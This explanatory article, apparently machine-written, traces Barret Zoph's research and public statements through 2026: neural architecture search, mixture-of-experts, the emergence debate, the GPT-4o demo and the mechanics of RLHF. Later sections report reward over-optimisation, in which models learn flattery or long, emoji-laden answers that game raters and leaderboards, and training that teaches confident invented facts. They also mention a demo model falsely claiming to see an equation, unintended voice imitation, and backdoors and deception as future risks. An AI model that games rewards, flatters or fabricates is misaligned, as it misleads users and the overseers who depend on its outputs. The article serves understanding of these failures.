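# Barret Zoph: research and public statements on AI, 2016–2026

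## Research at Google Brain, 2016–2022

Barret Zoph is an AI researcher who has worked on the automatic design of neural networks, very large language models and the training that turns such models into assistants like ChatGPT. He began in machine translation at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, working with Kevin Knight and Daniel Marcu, according to his homepage, *Barret Zoph*. He joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, in 2016 and moved to OpenAI in August 2022, where he eventually ran post-training. He announced his departure in September 2024 and co-founded a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, where he was chief technology officer. He returned to OpenAI in January 2026, left in June and joined Google DeepMind in August as a vice president of research. Most of these dates come from the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发*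 (2026).

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies and sums the numbers it receives and passes the result on. Training feeds in examples, measures the error in the output and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text (a token) in a very large corpus. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, refuses and uses tools. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce those with a high reward, so it needs no correct answer to copy. Zoph used RL from his first paper at Google, but at that point he used it to design networks rather than to shape a model's answers to users.

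Zoph's public record from his years at Google consists almost entirely of co-authored papers, which are only indirect evidence of what he himself thought.

### Neural architecture search

In the mid-2010s, engineers chose the number and type of a network's layers, and the connections between them, largely by hand. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a second, smaller network, called the controller, to make many of these choices. Zoph wrote the paper with Quoc Le while in Google Brain's residency programme.

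The method works because a string of numbers can specify a network's structure. The controller generates the string one number at a time, and each choice becomes an input to the next. In the image experiments, it chose the size and number of filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) for each layer. Height and width were each chosen from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. The controller also chose which earlier layers fed into the current one. The system then built the "child" network that the string described, trained it on 45,000 labelled images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward was the cube of that accuracy. Cubing widens the differences between high accuracies, so 90 and 95 percent become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.

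No formula links the controller's choices to the child's accuracy in a way that ordinary training could follow downhill. Zoph and Le therefore used a policy gradient, a rule for updating the controller that needs only the reward:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

J is the expected reward, θ the controller's parameters, m the number of child networks in a batch, aₜ the t-th choice in a string, Rₖ the reward of the k-th child, and b a running average of earlier results. The gradient of log P points in the direction that makes a choice more probable. The update raises the probability of every choice in a child network that beats the average and lowers it if the child falls short. Subtracting b makes the update less noisy while keeping it correct on average. A good choice in a bad network still becomes less probable, which helps explain why the method needed so many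 trials.

The search for an image-recognition network covered 12,800 candidates. It ran on 800 graphics processors, with 100 copies of the controller each training eight candidates at once. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) gives the duration as three to four weeks, which works out to roughly 17,000 to 22,000 processor-days.

The best network had an error rate of 3.65 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A comparable hand-designed network, DenseNet, had an error rate of 3.74 percent and ran slightly slower. The search itself produced a network with 4.47 percent error, which included two pooling layers (which shrink the image between stages) that Zoph and Le had positioned themselves. They then added 40 filters to every layer to reach 3.65 percent. Another version of DenseNet had already reached 3.46 percent, though it used a type of layer that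 Zoph and Le had left out. The second search, for the repeating unit of a text model, produced a clearer improvement. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell to 62.4 on the Penn Treebank text collection, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model.

Zoph's next papers reduced the computation that architecture search required and extended its use. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph and Vasudevan (2017) designed a search space whose results carry over from one dataset to another. This let them use building blocks found on CIFAR-10 for ImageNet, a far larger dataset, where the resulting network, NASNet, beat the best human design by 1.2 percentage points in accuracy with 28 percent less computation. *SNAS* (2018) lists that search at 1,800 processor-days, about a tenth of the original. Pham, Guan and colleagues, including Zoph, reduced the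 computation further in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018), known as ENAS. They treated every candidate network as part of one large graph with shared parameters, so new candidates did not have to be trained from scratch. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that this sharing keeps any single candidate from reaching its best performance. In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) applied search to the training data instead, looking for the best mix of rotations, shears and shifts to apply to images, and raised the ImageNet record by 0.4 points to 83.5 percent. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) notes that this search again took heavy computation because it meant training thousands of models to completion. On his homepage, Zoph calls his architecture search work "an impetus" for Google's AutoML effort to automate machine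 learning in research and products.

How much the controller's learning contributed is uncertain. In Zoph and Le's own comparison on the text task, the controller beat random search, both on the best network and on the average of the top ones. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested a stronger version of random search that dropped weak candidates early, so that the same budget covered more of them. This version had a CIFAR-10 error of 2.85 percent, against a published 2.89 for ENAS, and the two were about level on Penn Treebank (56.4 against 56.3). A newer method, DARTS, still did better than random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had implied. The result bears directly on ENAS but only indirectly on the 2016 paper, because few outsiders could have afforded to repeat that paper's search and Google had not released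 the search code. Still, if random search comes this close, a good part of the gain probably comes from how people chose the set of networks to search.

### Mixture-of-experts models

By 2021 Zoph was working on language models, usually with William Fedus, a colleague at Google Brain. They shared lead authorship of the main papers on mixture-of-experts models, and Fedus also co-authored the two 2022 papers on emergent abilities and instruction tuning.

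In an ordinary ("dense") network, every parameter is used to process every token, so a bigger model needs proportionally more computation. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this by replacing some layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer sent each token to just one expert, and found that quality held up while computation and communication between chips fell. Earlier researchers had assumed that the router must pick at least two experts per token, because it could not learn without comparing them.

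The router multiplies the token's representation x by a matrix of learned weights, which gives a score hᵢ for each expert i. It then turns the scores into probabilities, and the layer's output y is the chosen expert's result Eᵢ(x) scaled by its probability:

pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

y = pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), for the expert i with the highest pᵢ(x)

Suppose that a layer has four experts and that the router gives one token the scores below.

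| Expert | Score hᵢ | exp(hᵢ) | Probability pᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Expert 1 processes the token and the layer outputs 0.61 · E₁(x). The older two-expert scheme would have added 0.22 · E₂(x) and roughly doubled the expert computation. The layer holds the parameters of four experts but runs only one of them for each token. The output is multiplied by 0.61 even though only one expert runs, because the training error reaches the router through this factor and adjusts it.

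Because of hardware constraints, each expert can process only a fixed number of tokens per batch. With 800 tokens in a batch, four experts and a safety factor of 1.25, each expert can take 250. If the router sends 300 tokens to expert 1, 50 of them skip the layer and pass on unchanged. To balance the load, Fedus and colleagues added a penalty proportional to N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts, this expression equals 1 if the load is even and 4 if the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1. In practice, typically under 1 percent of tokens skipped the layer.

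On the same hardware, the Switch model took 62.8 hours to reach a set quality level, compared with 80.1 hours for an older mixture-of-experts model and 131.1 hours for a larger dense model. Zoph and his co-authors reported pretraining speed-ups of up to seven times and built models with more than a trillion parameters, which was unusually large for 2021.

These models were also fragile. The trillion-parameter version trained quickly but did worse than smaller models after fine-tuning on common benchmarks, and some large runs diverged: their error shot up and training failed. In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), with Fedus as joint lead author, measured this instability on a medium-sized model, where four of six baseline runs stayed stable. Several known remedies made every run stable but reduced the model's quality, and tighter limits on the size of each update reduced it severely.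 *ST-MoE* introduced another penalty, the router z-loss, which for each token is the square of log Σⱼ exp(hⱼ). For the token in the table, this is about 6.2. If all four scores were ten times larger, it would be about 400, so the penalty pushes the router towards small scores. Small scores are safer because computers round large numbers more coarsely, and the exponential function magnifies the rounding errors.

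All three runs with the z-loss were stable, with slightly better quality. This is limited evidence, because if a third of runs fail without the z-loss, three in a row would still succeed about 30 percent of the time. Better evidence comes from the 269-billion-parameter model that Zoph and colleagues later trained, which used roughly as much compute as a dense 32-billion-parameter model. Earlier models of this type had given disappointing results after fine-tuning, but this one set records at the time in reasoning, summarisation and question answering.

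### Emergent abilities

Two papers from 2022 relate more closely to safety. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022), which had sixteen authors including Zoph and Fedus, defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

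"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022), which Zoph co-wrote with Jason Wei and others, drew on published results rather than training new large models. These included results on eight tasks across five model families. On short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 failed even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion without the redesign they had suggested. The paper also classed chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, as emergent, because it beat ordinary prompting only from about 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues did not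 regard such thresholds as fixed, and they listed 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM succeeded where larger, older models had failed.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) argues near its end that if useful abilities can appear without anyone training for them, risks can too. It lists backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as possible risks in future models. Its evidence on existing harms was mixed. Larger models did better on one test of gender bias in occupations, but on another benchmark bias could grow with scale when the context was ambiguous. Larger models also memorised more of their training data, and larger GPT-3 models repeated more human falsehoods. The paper acknowledges that research on emergence encourages scaling, and gives this as a reason to watch for risks that grow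 with scale. It mentions data filtering, forecasting, governance and automated searches for harmful behaviour as countermeasures, but tests none of them. Because the paper has sixteen authors, the passage is weak evidence of Zoph's own view.

The main reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford (NeurIPS 2023), argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, exact-match scoring of a sum with a five-digit answer gives credit only when all five digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, this happens with probability p⁵. As p rises in even steps from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the exact-match score goes from 0.03 to 3 to 33 percent and appears to jump. For the same models and outputs, the average number of wrong digits falls in a straight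 line, from 4 to 2.5 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues then checked this on real models. GPT-3's sudden gains in arithmetic became gradual under a score that counts wrong tokens, and testing on more questions showed that even the small models had been slightly above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also produced "emergence" in image networks by choosing a suitable score. They concluded that some of the reported cases look like mirages, but did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

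Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They wrote that exact-match scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and showed that a smoother measure improved in small models whose test scores were still at chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because the jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading is itself a step function, because the score changes from 0 to 1 as soon as the right option becomes the most probable.

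If ability grows smoothly under the right measure, developers can forecast dangerous capabilities from smaller models, giving them earlier warning. This is only partly reassuring, because a harmful task with many steps may succeed only when every step is right. The all-or-nothing score is then the one that matters, even if the accuracy of each step improves smoothly.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed the metric explanation without restoring the original picture. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey they have since updated, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci side mostly with Schaeffer's critics. They object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, since answering 2724 instead of 9724 counts as only one error. They also cite Gu and colleagues (2025), who found abrupt transitions in how much factual knowledge models acquire, using validation loss, a continuous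 measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures. But the survey also describes a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. The study covered 1,186 models on six of them and 4,569 on six harder ones.

The most useful result in the survey is probably that of Zhao and colleagues (2026), because it explains how both camps could be looking at real data. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for the random starting point. Near the critical size, some runs failed and others succeeded, with no runs in between. Performance in a single run therefore does jump, while the probability of success rises gradually with size, so one training run per model size is too little evidence for forecasting risk. The study used synthetic tasks,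 with a follow-up on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it is not certain that the finding applies to the largest systems. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reject the terms of the debate, arguing that no performance curve can establish emergence, which requires evidence of a new, simpler mechanism inside the network. As late as October 2026, the textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

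### Instruction tuning

Zoph's other safety-relevant paper of 2022 is about instruction tuning, which means further training a pretrained model on many tasks written as instructions with good answers, so that it also follows instructions for tasks outside that training set. Wei and colleagues had classed the technique as emergent because, in an early Google experiment, it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only at around 68 billion. They added that another group soon obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

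*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou et al., 2022), whose many authors included Zoph and Fedus, tested how well instruction finetuning scales. The researchers increased the number of tasks to 1,836, varied the size of the model and added examples with written-out reasoning. The largest model, a 540-billion-parameter PaLM, gained 9.4 percent on average over its untuned version and scored 75.2 percent, then a record, on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects. The work also produced Flan-T5, a family of five models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, which Google released under an open licence (*Transformer models*, 2023).

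The group also tested for toxicity and bias, and reported that tuned models did better than untuned ones on several of the tests. This is a modest safety result, because such tests measure offensive wording and stereotypes in short outputs, not the deception or hidden triggers that Wei and colleagues had warned about.

The paper appeared in October 2022, after Zoph had left for OpenAI. By then, OpenAI had combined instruction tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on people's choices between answers provides the reward. Human raters had preferred the output of OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of much larger models.

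## Public statements while running post-training at OpenAI, 2022–2024

Zoph joined OpenAI in August or September 2022 (accounts differ), shortly before the company launched ChatGPT on 30 November. He wrote in his 2024 departure note, which Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reprints in full, that he "helped build the post-training team from scratch" with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and others, and then ran it. In May 2024, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, introduced him on stage as one of OpenAI's research leads. When he left that September, he was vice president of research for post-training.

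On his homepage, Zoph described his team's work as "alignment, tool use, evaluations, ChatGPT, Search, multi-modality and much more". Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend, and here it probably refers to the behaviour of existing products. In its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on one of the models Zoph's team worked on, OpenAI wrote that it aligns models to human preferences during post-training, and that most of its effective testing and safeguards come after pretraining because filtering the training data cannot deal with harms that depend on context. Schulman and Zoph later spoke about this work at Stanford, whose institute for human-centred AI (HAI) listed "addressing alignment issues" among the challenges they would cover.

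The system card credits Zoph and Schulman as leads of the post-training organisation, and Zoph's former Google colleague Fedus as one of two post-training leads for the language model. It lists Johannes Heidecke as overall safety lead and Saachi Jain as safety lead for audio, and does not credit Zoph with safety work or with contributing to the card itself. A separate "superalignment" team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, worked on how to control future systems far more capable than people. Zoph's job therefore directly affected how safely ChatGPT behaved, but other teams were mainly responsible for long-term risk.

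### Posts on ChatGPT and the board crisis

Zoph made few public statements of his own in these years. He posted in December 2022, after the launch of ChatGPT, and again in November 2023, when he praised the commitment of OpenAI's staff and its leadership.

The second post followed the dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive, and his return days later. OpenAI's board removed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the following Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The signatories accused the board of telling the leadership team that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission".

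Wired reported in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* that 738 of about 770 employees had signed the letter making this threat. It named Sutskever as a signatory but did not mention Zoph. Because about 95 percent of employees signed, any given employee probably did, and a signature would be weak evidence of that person's views on safety.

People who worried about AI were on both sides of the crisis. Altman and Sutskever opposed each other when the board fired Altman, though both had signed a public statement in May 2023 that called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. Zoph's praise for the leadership is evidence of loyalty to the company and its managers, but it is weak evidence of his views on how fast or how cautiously OpenAI should build its models.

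### The GPT-4o demonstration

Zoph's longest public appearance in this period was the livestream in which OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could take in text, sound and images and answer aloud. He presented it with Murati and Mark Chen, another research lead. *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) dates the launch to 13 May 2024.

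ChatGPT's earlier voice mode ran three models in sequence. One turned speech into text, another wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. Each handover added delay, and Chen told viewers that users had been waiting two or three seconds for an answer. GPT-4o did all of this in a single network, and OpenAI later gave its average response time to audio as 320 milliseconds, similar to a person's in conversation. A single network can also respond to what a transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice or heavy breathing.

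The transcript in Coconote's *New GPT-40 Launch Announcement* has no speaker labels, but the context makes clear that Zoph performed three of the tasks. He began by writing 3x + 1 = 4 on paper and asking for hints without the solution. The model's reply included a claim to see the equation, which he had not yet shown it. Once he pointed his camera at the page, its first hint was to get the x terms on one side, and he subtracted 1 to reach 3x = 3. The next hint was a question about which operation undoes multiplication. He guessed subtraction, and the model corrected him. He then divided by 3 to get x = 1, which it confirmed. Afterwards he showed it a note reading "I love ChatGPT".

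Zoph next copied some code into ChatGPT's desktop app and asked, by voice, for a one-sentence description. The code fetched a year of weather data and smoothed the temperatures with a rolling average, which replaces each value with the mean of neighbouring values. According to the model, the plot's lines would look more jagged without the smoothing function. Zoph ran the code and shared his screen with the app. The model identified July and August as the hottest months, with maximum temperatures of roughly 25 to 30 degrees, and answered his question about whether the axis was in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

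For the last task, a viewer asked whether the model could tell what someone was feeling from their face. Zoph offered a selfie. The model described a wooden surface, apparently from an image he had sent earlier, and he replied that he was "not actually a table". On the next attempt, it said he looked happy and cheerful, with perhaps a touch of excitement. Zoph said he was in a good mood because the presentation was showing "how useful and amazing you are", and the model replied that he was making it blush.

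Zoph gave the model instructions, joked and briefly summarised what the product could do, but he did not discuss safety. Murati did so before bringing him and Chen on stage, saying that real-time audio and vision posed new challenges and that OpenAI was consulting governments, the media and civil society. Good Morning America quoted her on the team's work on "mitigation against misuse" and reported that the company would release the model gradually to prevent abuse. Both were speaking for OpenAI, and the fact that Murati covered safety on stage does not show what Zoph thought about the risks.

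### What OpenAI later reported about voice

OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, almost three months after the livestreamed demonstration. By then it had released the model's text output, but voice was only in a limited trial. More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, had looked for harmful behaviour from early March to late June, so testing was still under way during the demonstration.

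The most unusual problem was that the model, in rare cases, unintentionally imitated the user's voice when answering. The same ability could help a fraudster impersonate someone. In post-training, OpenAI used recordings of approved voices as examples for the model to copy. It also added a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice while the model is speaking and stops the output if the voice does not match an approved one. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false (a precision of 0.96).

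OpenAI also trained the model not to identify anyone, including celebrities, from their voice, and to refuse questions that can't be answered from sound alone, such as how intelligent a speaker is. The model could still give a hedged answer about a speaker's accent. The table shows the share of correct responses before and after this training.

| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
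| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answers when identification is allowed, as with famous quotations | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Handles questions about personal traits correctly | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Refusals learned from text also carried over well to speech. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95 percent of text tests and 93 percent of audio tests. This is probably the card's best evidence that post-training is valuable as a safety method, because it suggests that developers don't have to reteach every refusal for each new kind of input. But OpenAI made most of its audio tests by converting written prompts to speech, which leaves out much of the noise and overlapping talk of real conversations. Testers saw signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards, and Chen had presented the ability to interrupt the model as one of its main improvements.

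On stage, the presenters had asked for a bedtime story for Zoph with "maximal emotion", then in a robotic voice and finally sung. This expressive voice raised a similar issue, as testers worried that emotive speech might make falsehoods more convincing. OpenAI's own study of political persuasion, with over 3,800 participants, found that AI audio clips shifted opinion 78 percent as much as human ones, and AI conversations 65 percent as much. The company rated voice a low persuasion risk, while text narrowly reached medium. By August it had also instructed the trial version not to sing, as a precaution against reproducing copyrighted music.

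OpenAI had observed possible signs of emotional reliance but had not measured it. Some early testers spoke to the model in ways that suggested a bond, for example "This is our last day together." The company said these cases appeared benign and that it would study how such effects develop over time. It thought companionship from a model might help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human contact and affect healthy relationships. It also thought a model that always lets the user interrupt might change people's manners with one another, and that one that remembers personal details and completes tasks could encourage dependence.

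The card gives no figure for how many users formed attachments, so it shows that the risk is plausible but not how often harm occurs. The warmth OpenAI demonstrated in May, including the reply to Zoph about blushing, is the kind of behaviour that could produce such attachments. Post-training plays a large part in setting that tone, and Zoph shared responsibility for the organisation that did this work. The warnings are OpenAI's, however, and he did not comment on them in his known statements from the time.

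### The September 2024 departures

Murati announced on 25 September 2024 that she was leaving OpenAI. The Hill reported that Zoph and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, said within hours that they were leaving too.

In a note to colleagues that he also posted on X, Zoph called his decision to leave OpenAI "very difficult". He wrote that it felt like "a natural point for me to explore new opportunities outside of OpenAI" and that the choice was a personal one about the next phase of his career. He thanked Altman and Brockman for their support and praised McGrew as an excellent manager. He said the post-training team had many talented leaders and was in good hands, and that he was "very optimistic about the future trajectory of the company".

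Zoph's farewell note did not mention safety, alignment or risk. The omission is weak evidence of anything, since farewell notes are usually polite and he was writing to people he had just managed. Safety could be mentioned, however. In the message that Neowin reprints beside his, Murati listed moving safety research from theory into practice among the company's achievements. McGrew also left safety out and said it was time to take a break.

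In a post quoted in Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024), Altman said that the three had decided to leave "independently of each other and amicably". He told staff that he had learned of Murati's decision only that morning, and that it then made sense to announce all three departures together and arrange a single handover. He admitted that the change was abrupt. According to Altman, Murati explained that there is never a good time, that a slower exit would have leaked and that she wanted to go while the company was doing well.

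Altman had an obvious interest in presenting the departures as unconnected. Hetzner (2024) noted in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* that OpenAI was then seeking new investment at a reported valuation of $150 billion and planning to remove its non-profit board's control. But nothing in Zoph's note contradicts Altman's account. Zoph and Murati later founded Thinking Machines Lab together. They may have already planned to work together in September, or decided to do so after leaving separately.

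Observers quickly looked for a common cause because OpenAI had already lost many of its safety researchers that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at the company until April, told Fortune that of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do most economically valuable work, only about 16 remained. He thought that people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, but said he could not speak to the reasons for every resignation (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record on safety. The interview appeared a month before Zoph left, so Kokotajlo's count does not include him.

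Leike had made the most direct criticism. When he resigned in May, the month GPT-4o launched, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote as the leader of long-term safety research, while Zoph's team was responsible for much of what made the products work.

Schulman is the closer comparison, because he and Zoph had built the post-training team together. In August he left for Anthropic, a rival AI company, to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. In the note reproduced in *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, he denied leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and said that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". Kokotajlo had nevertheless counted him among the safety departures, which is fair as a description of the work OpenAI lost but does not override Schulman's own explanation for leaving.

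Zoph's wording the following month closely resembled Schulman's. Schulman had called his decision personal and said it reflected where he wanted to put his efforts "in the next phase of my career". Zoph said his was about "how I want to evolve the next phase of my career". Unlike Schulman, who said he wanted to work on alignment, Zoph did not name a field. He neither complained about OpenAI's safety work, as Leike had, nor defended it, as Schulman had.

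## The January 2025 Stanford talk on how ChatGPT was trained

Four months after announcing his departure from OpenAI, Zoph discussed his work there in a seminar on ChatGPT that he and Schulman gave at Stanford on 28 January 2025. The event page, Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025), still gave Zoph's OpenAI title and listed Schulman as a researcher at Anthropic. According to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, Murati had recruited both men for her new company by January.

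In their abstract, the speakers promised a history of ChatGPT from early prototypes to a large-scale product, then the difficulties of post-training and some solutions. They planned to end with open problems, including ethics, factual accuracy and the model's understanding of context. They wrote as "we", without dividing the subjects between them or taking a position on any. The abstract suggests that Zoph saw alignment and accuracy as part of the ordinary work of building ChatGPT, but it does not show which failures he thought most serious or which remedies he preferred. On 17 February, AINews' *LLaDA* (2025) mentioned the talk among the possible lead stories of the day.

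Schulman's views are easier to trace because he had already lectured and published on the weaknesses of RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Schulman's work and later university courses explain the methods and problems the abstract refers to, but they are not evidence of Zoph's opinions.

### Example answers and invented facts

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. It may respond to one question with several more, because lists of questions are common in its training data. InstructGPT was OpenAI's attempt to fix this, and a course at UC Berkeley (2026) presents it as the precursor of ChatGPT. In their 2022 paper, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described training it in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to copy. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings.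 Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make highly ranked kinds of answer more likely. For ChatGPT, OpenAI kept these steps but had its trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

Copying example answers is called supervised fine-tuning, and instruction tuning is its most common form. Training reduces this loss:

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

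Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the human answer, and π is the probability the model gives that token. The loss falls as the model gives the human answer a higher probability.

One drawback, according to a Stanford course (2026), is that people often write suboptimal answers, and the model learns to copy those too. A less obvious problem is that a correct example can encourage the model to make things up. Jia, in a lecture that refers to an earlier talk by Schulman, compares two training examples. If the question is when the US Declaration of Independence was signed, the answer probably appeared many times in the pretraining data, and the example teaches the model to retrieve what it has stored. If the question is when Robin Jia was born, the model probably has nothing stored, so it can learn only that a question about a birthday calls for a confidently stated date.

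The trainer cannot easily avoid this, because the best answer depends on what the model knows. OpenAI acknowledged this when it launched ChatGPT, and added that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered.

RL can address this problem because it grades the model's own attempts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −2. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. The model does best by answering when it is fairly sure and otherwise admitting ignorance. But this grading requires a source of truth, and OpenAI said at ChatGPT's launch that its RL training had none. Even so, on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with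 41 percent for GPT-3.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. The ranking step uses this. Each InstructGPT contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. They then trained a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The standard formula, which Park (2026), in *Post-Training of Large Language Models*, also teaches, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

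P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the person did choose A, the loss for that pair is:

L = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference of 0.8 means a predicted probability of 0.69 that a person prefers A. If the rater did choose A, the loss is 0.37. If the rater chose B, the model had given that choice a probability of only 0.31, so the loss is 1.17. Training then lowers A's score and raises B's, pushing more than twice as hard as it would if the rater had chosen A. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, because only the difference matters.

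The reward model's scores can be no better than the human choices it learns from. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, which is roughly what the formula predicts for answers whose scores differ by 1. Where they disagree, the reward model learns something like an average. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues did not present them as representative of all the model's users. On political questions, a reward model trained this way could pass on the leanings of the contractors or of their instructions, because it learns only from preferences, with no separate information about whether the preferred answer is fair. Political bias could also come from the pretraining text, and the comparisons alone are not enough to tell which source is responsible.

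Raters also have predictable weaknesses. Lambert notes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that average users prefer longer answers, which seem more thorough and trustworthy. By 2024, small models were winning automated chat tests simply by writing long answers. One with 7 billion parameters appeared to beat GPT-4, and the designers of two tests added corrections for length. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. The entry was a special version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released was later ranked far lower.

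### The penalty for drifting too far

Left alone, the RL step would find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training maximises the average of:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here y is a whole answer, π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π's answers have moved from π₀'s. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some pretraining into this step, because RL had made the model worse at some other tasks.

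The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which makes the effect of β easy to calculate. Suppose the reward is 1.0 for a sound answer and, mistakenly, 1.5 for a flattering one, and the starting model is 200 times more likely to give the sound answer. With β at 0.2, the extra reward multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5/0.2), or about 12, so the sound answer is still about 16 times more likely. With β at 0.02, the factor is exp(25), or about 72 billion, and a fully trained model would flatter almost every time.

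Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023, in an experiment that Lambert calls seminal. Having people judge all the answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They used its labelled comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against one small model and scored the results with both that model and the large one. The score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose and then fell. When the small model had more parameters, the fall came later and was more gradual. This is strong evidence for the general pattern, although the exact curves may differ with real people.

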